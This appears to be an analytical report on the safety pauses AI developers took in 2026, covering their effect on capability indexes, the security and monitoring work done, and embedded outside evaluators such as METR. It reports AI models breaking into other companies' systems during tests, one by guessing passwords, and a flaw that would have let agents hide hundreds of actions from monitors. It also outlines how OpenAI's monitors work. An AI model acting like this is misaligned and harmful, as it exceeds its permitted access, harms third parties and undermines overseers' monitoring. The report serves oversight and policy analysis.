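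Companies also imitated each other to some extent. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to seem more attentive to safety while trying not to lose customers to each other. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, though Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. These examples mildly support Amodei's claim that good practices spread through competition. But the companies were also all having similar accidents, which gave them a simpler reason to act alike. Muse had broken into another company's systems during a test, and Meta said that a misconfiguration had let the model reach the internet.

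Google was less open about its own accident. In May its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test, in one case by guessing passwords. KTVU reports that Google disclosed the break-ins on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. The Gemini case suggests the complaint is fair, because for four months Google's competitors had no public information about an accident that might have changed their plans.

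### Whether capability grew more slowly

The pauses had no visible effect on public measures of capability. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, about 13 months after GPT-5 scored 150. That is a gain of nearly 15 points a year, slightly above the recent trend of 14, even though OpenAI had slowed its work on Astra in August.

A second index has scores from before and after the September pause. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place with 53 points on 7 September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and GPT-6.2 Astra had 62. If Artificial Analysis scored both pairs in the same way, the best score rose by 12 points in about two months.

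OpenAI's three-point deficit should not be attributed to its pause. Anthropic had slowed down too, the companies released their models on different dates, and each model took many months to develop. A three-point gap could easily have appeared without any pause.

The pauses were also too short for these indexes to detect. The frontier rises by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 0.27 points a week. The table shows how much it would normally rise during each slowdown of known length.

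| Slowdown | Length | Normal rise in that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause of reinforcement learning in August | 2 weeks | 0.5 points |
| OpenAI's broader pause in September | 11 days | 0.4 points |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | 6 weeks, the minimum | 1.6 points |

The frontier would lose this much only if every company stopped completely, but in each case one company stopped only part of its work. The estimate for a single model can also vary by a similar amount. OpenAI's o1 has 142.3 points in one edition of Epoch AI's tables and 142.7 in another, a difference about equal to the normal rise over 11 days. Ho and colleagues' method usually needed two to three months to detect a doubling of speed, so it would probably miss a two-week pause.

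The frontier also rises in jumps, because the best score changes only when somebody releases a better model. If a model that would raise the best score by three points comes out two weeks late, the graph stays flat for two more weeks and then shows the same jump. Companies also move release dates for commercial and technical reasons, so an outsider couldn't tell this delay from an ordinary one.

Catching up after a pause reduces its effect further. In Gan's scenario, a complete six-week halt at the start would delay the end of development by about two and a half weeks. The scenario assumes more automation than Anthropic had in 2026, but Anthropic's chips and smaller-scale research should help it recover some of the lost time in the same way.

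Anthropic's delay is also too recent to have affected any released model. Any effect could appear in the indexes only after the company releases the model it would have started in November.

The changes that outlast the pauses may slow development more than the pauses themselves. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers for as long as it runs. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic, which had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. If they stay there after January, fewer people will work on the following model's capability throughout its development.

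These cases therefore don't show whether slowing down works, because they are consistent with either a small delay or none. An evaluator inside the companies could get better evidence by comparing planned training dates with actual ones and checking what the chips were used for in between.

### What the companies did with the time

The argument for a slowdown depends largely on whether developers use the extra time to improve safety. Both companies report doing a lot of this work. Amodei says Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing some outside software with its own. Mathur adds that it now assesses whether major new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training.

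The figure of 18,000 doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain, and Amodei says AI tools are finding flaws on this scale across the industry. The restricted clusters are probably more important, because the risk of stolen weights was one of Anthropic's main reasons for the delay and the clusters directly address it.

OpenAI's new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

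Such a rule might have made a large difference in July, when OpenAI took days to connect the attack to its own agents. Under the rule, uncertainty leads to a pause instead of more waiting. But it only works if staff follow it even when a false alarm could interrupt an expensive training run.

The public can verify one benefit of the September pause. While attacking OpenAI's defences, the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software. Attackers could have exploited it to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. After OpenAI told them about the danger, they released one and published a record of the flaw.

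Outside reviews have had more mixed results. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several serious vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, found during a trial review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had since repaired every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified most of the repairs, The Straits Times reports.

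Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of one-off decisions, and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. The companies have built more controls since then, but they still decide for themselves when to pause and restart.

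### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly an employee's access, could make such decisions easier to check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work with this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish all the relevant information because some would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

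Anthropic has given six METR employees computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

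Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. It also plans a middle level of access, at which evaluators would receive more information than SecureBio does and could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

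The right to publish was difficult to negotiate. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could say, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But an evaluator can need to know those secrets. For example, a new model design might make the model's reasoning harder to follow, and METR can't see the design.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. But bank supervisors answer to a government, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and can presumably stop inviting them. METR's right to challenge redactions in public gives it some protection, since removing a critic would attract attention. A legal right to enter would protect evaluators better.

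Evaluators can also measure the speed of AI development. In November, METR estimated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's progress. A regulator would need measurements like this to know whether a limit was slowing development or faster automated research had offset its effect.

Anthropic's decision in January will be a good test of how much embedded evaluators can do. METR should be able to see whether the company has improved its security and alignment as much as it intended before pretraining begins. If METR publishes its view of the decision, outsiders won't have to rely on Anthropic's account of whether the delay was long enough.
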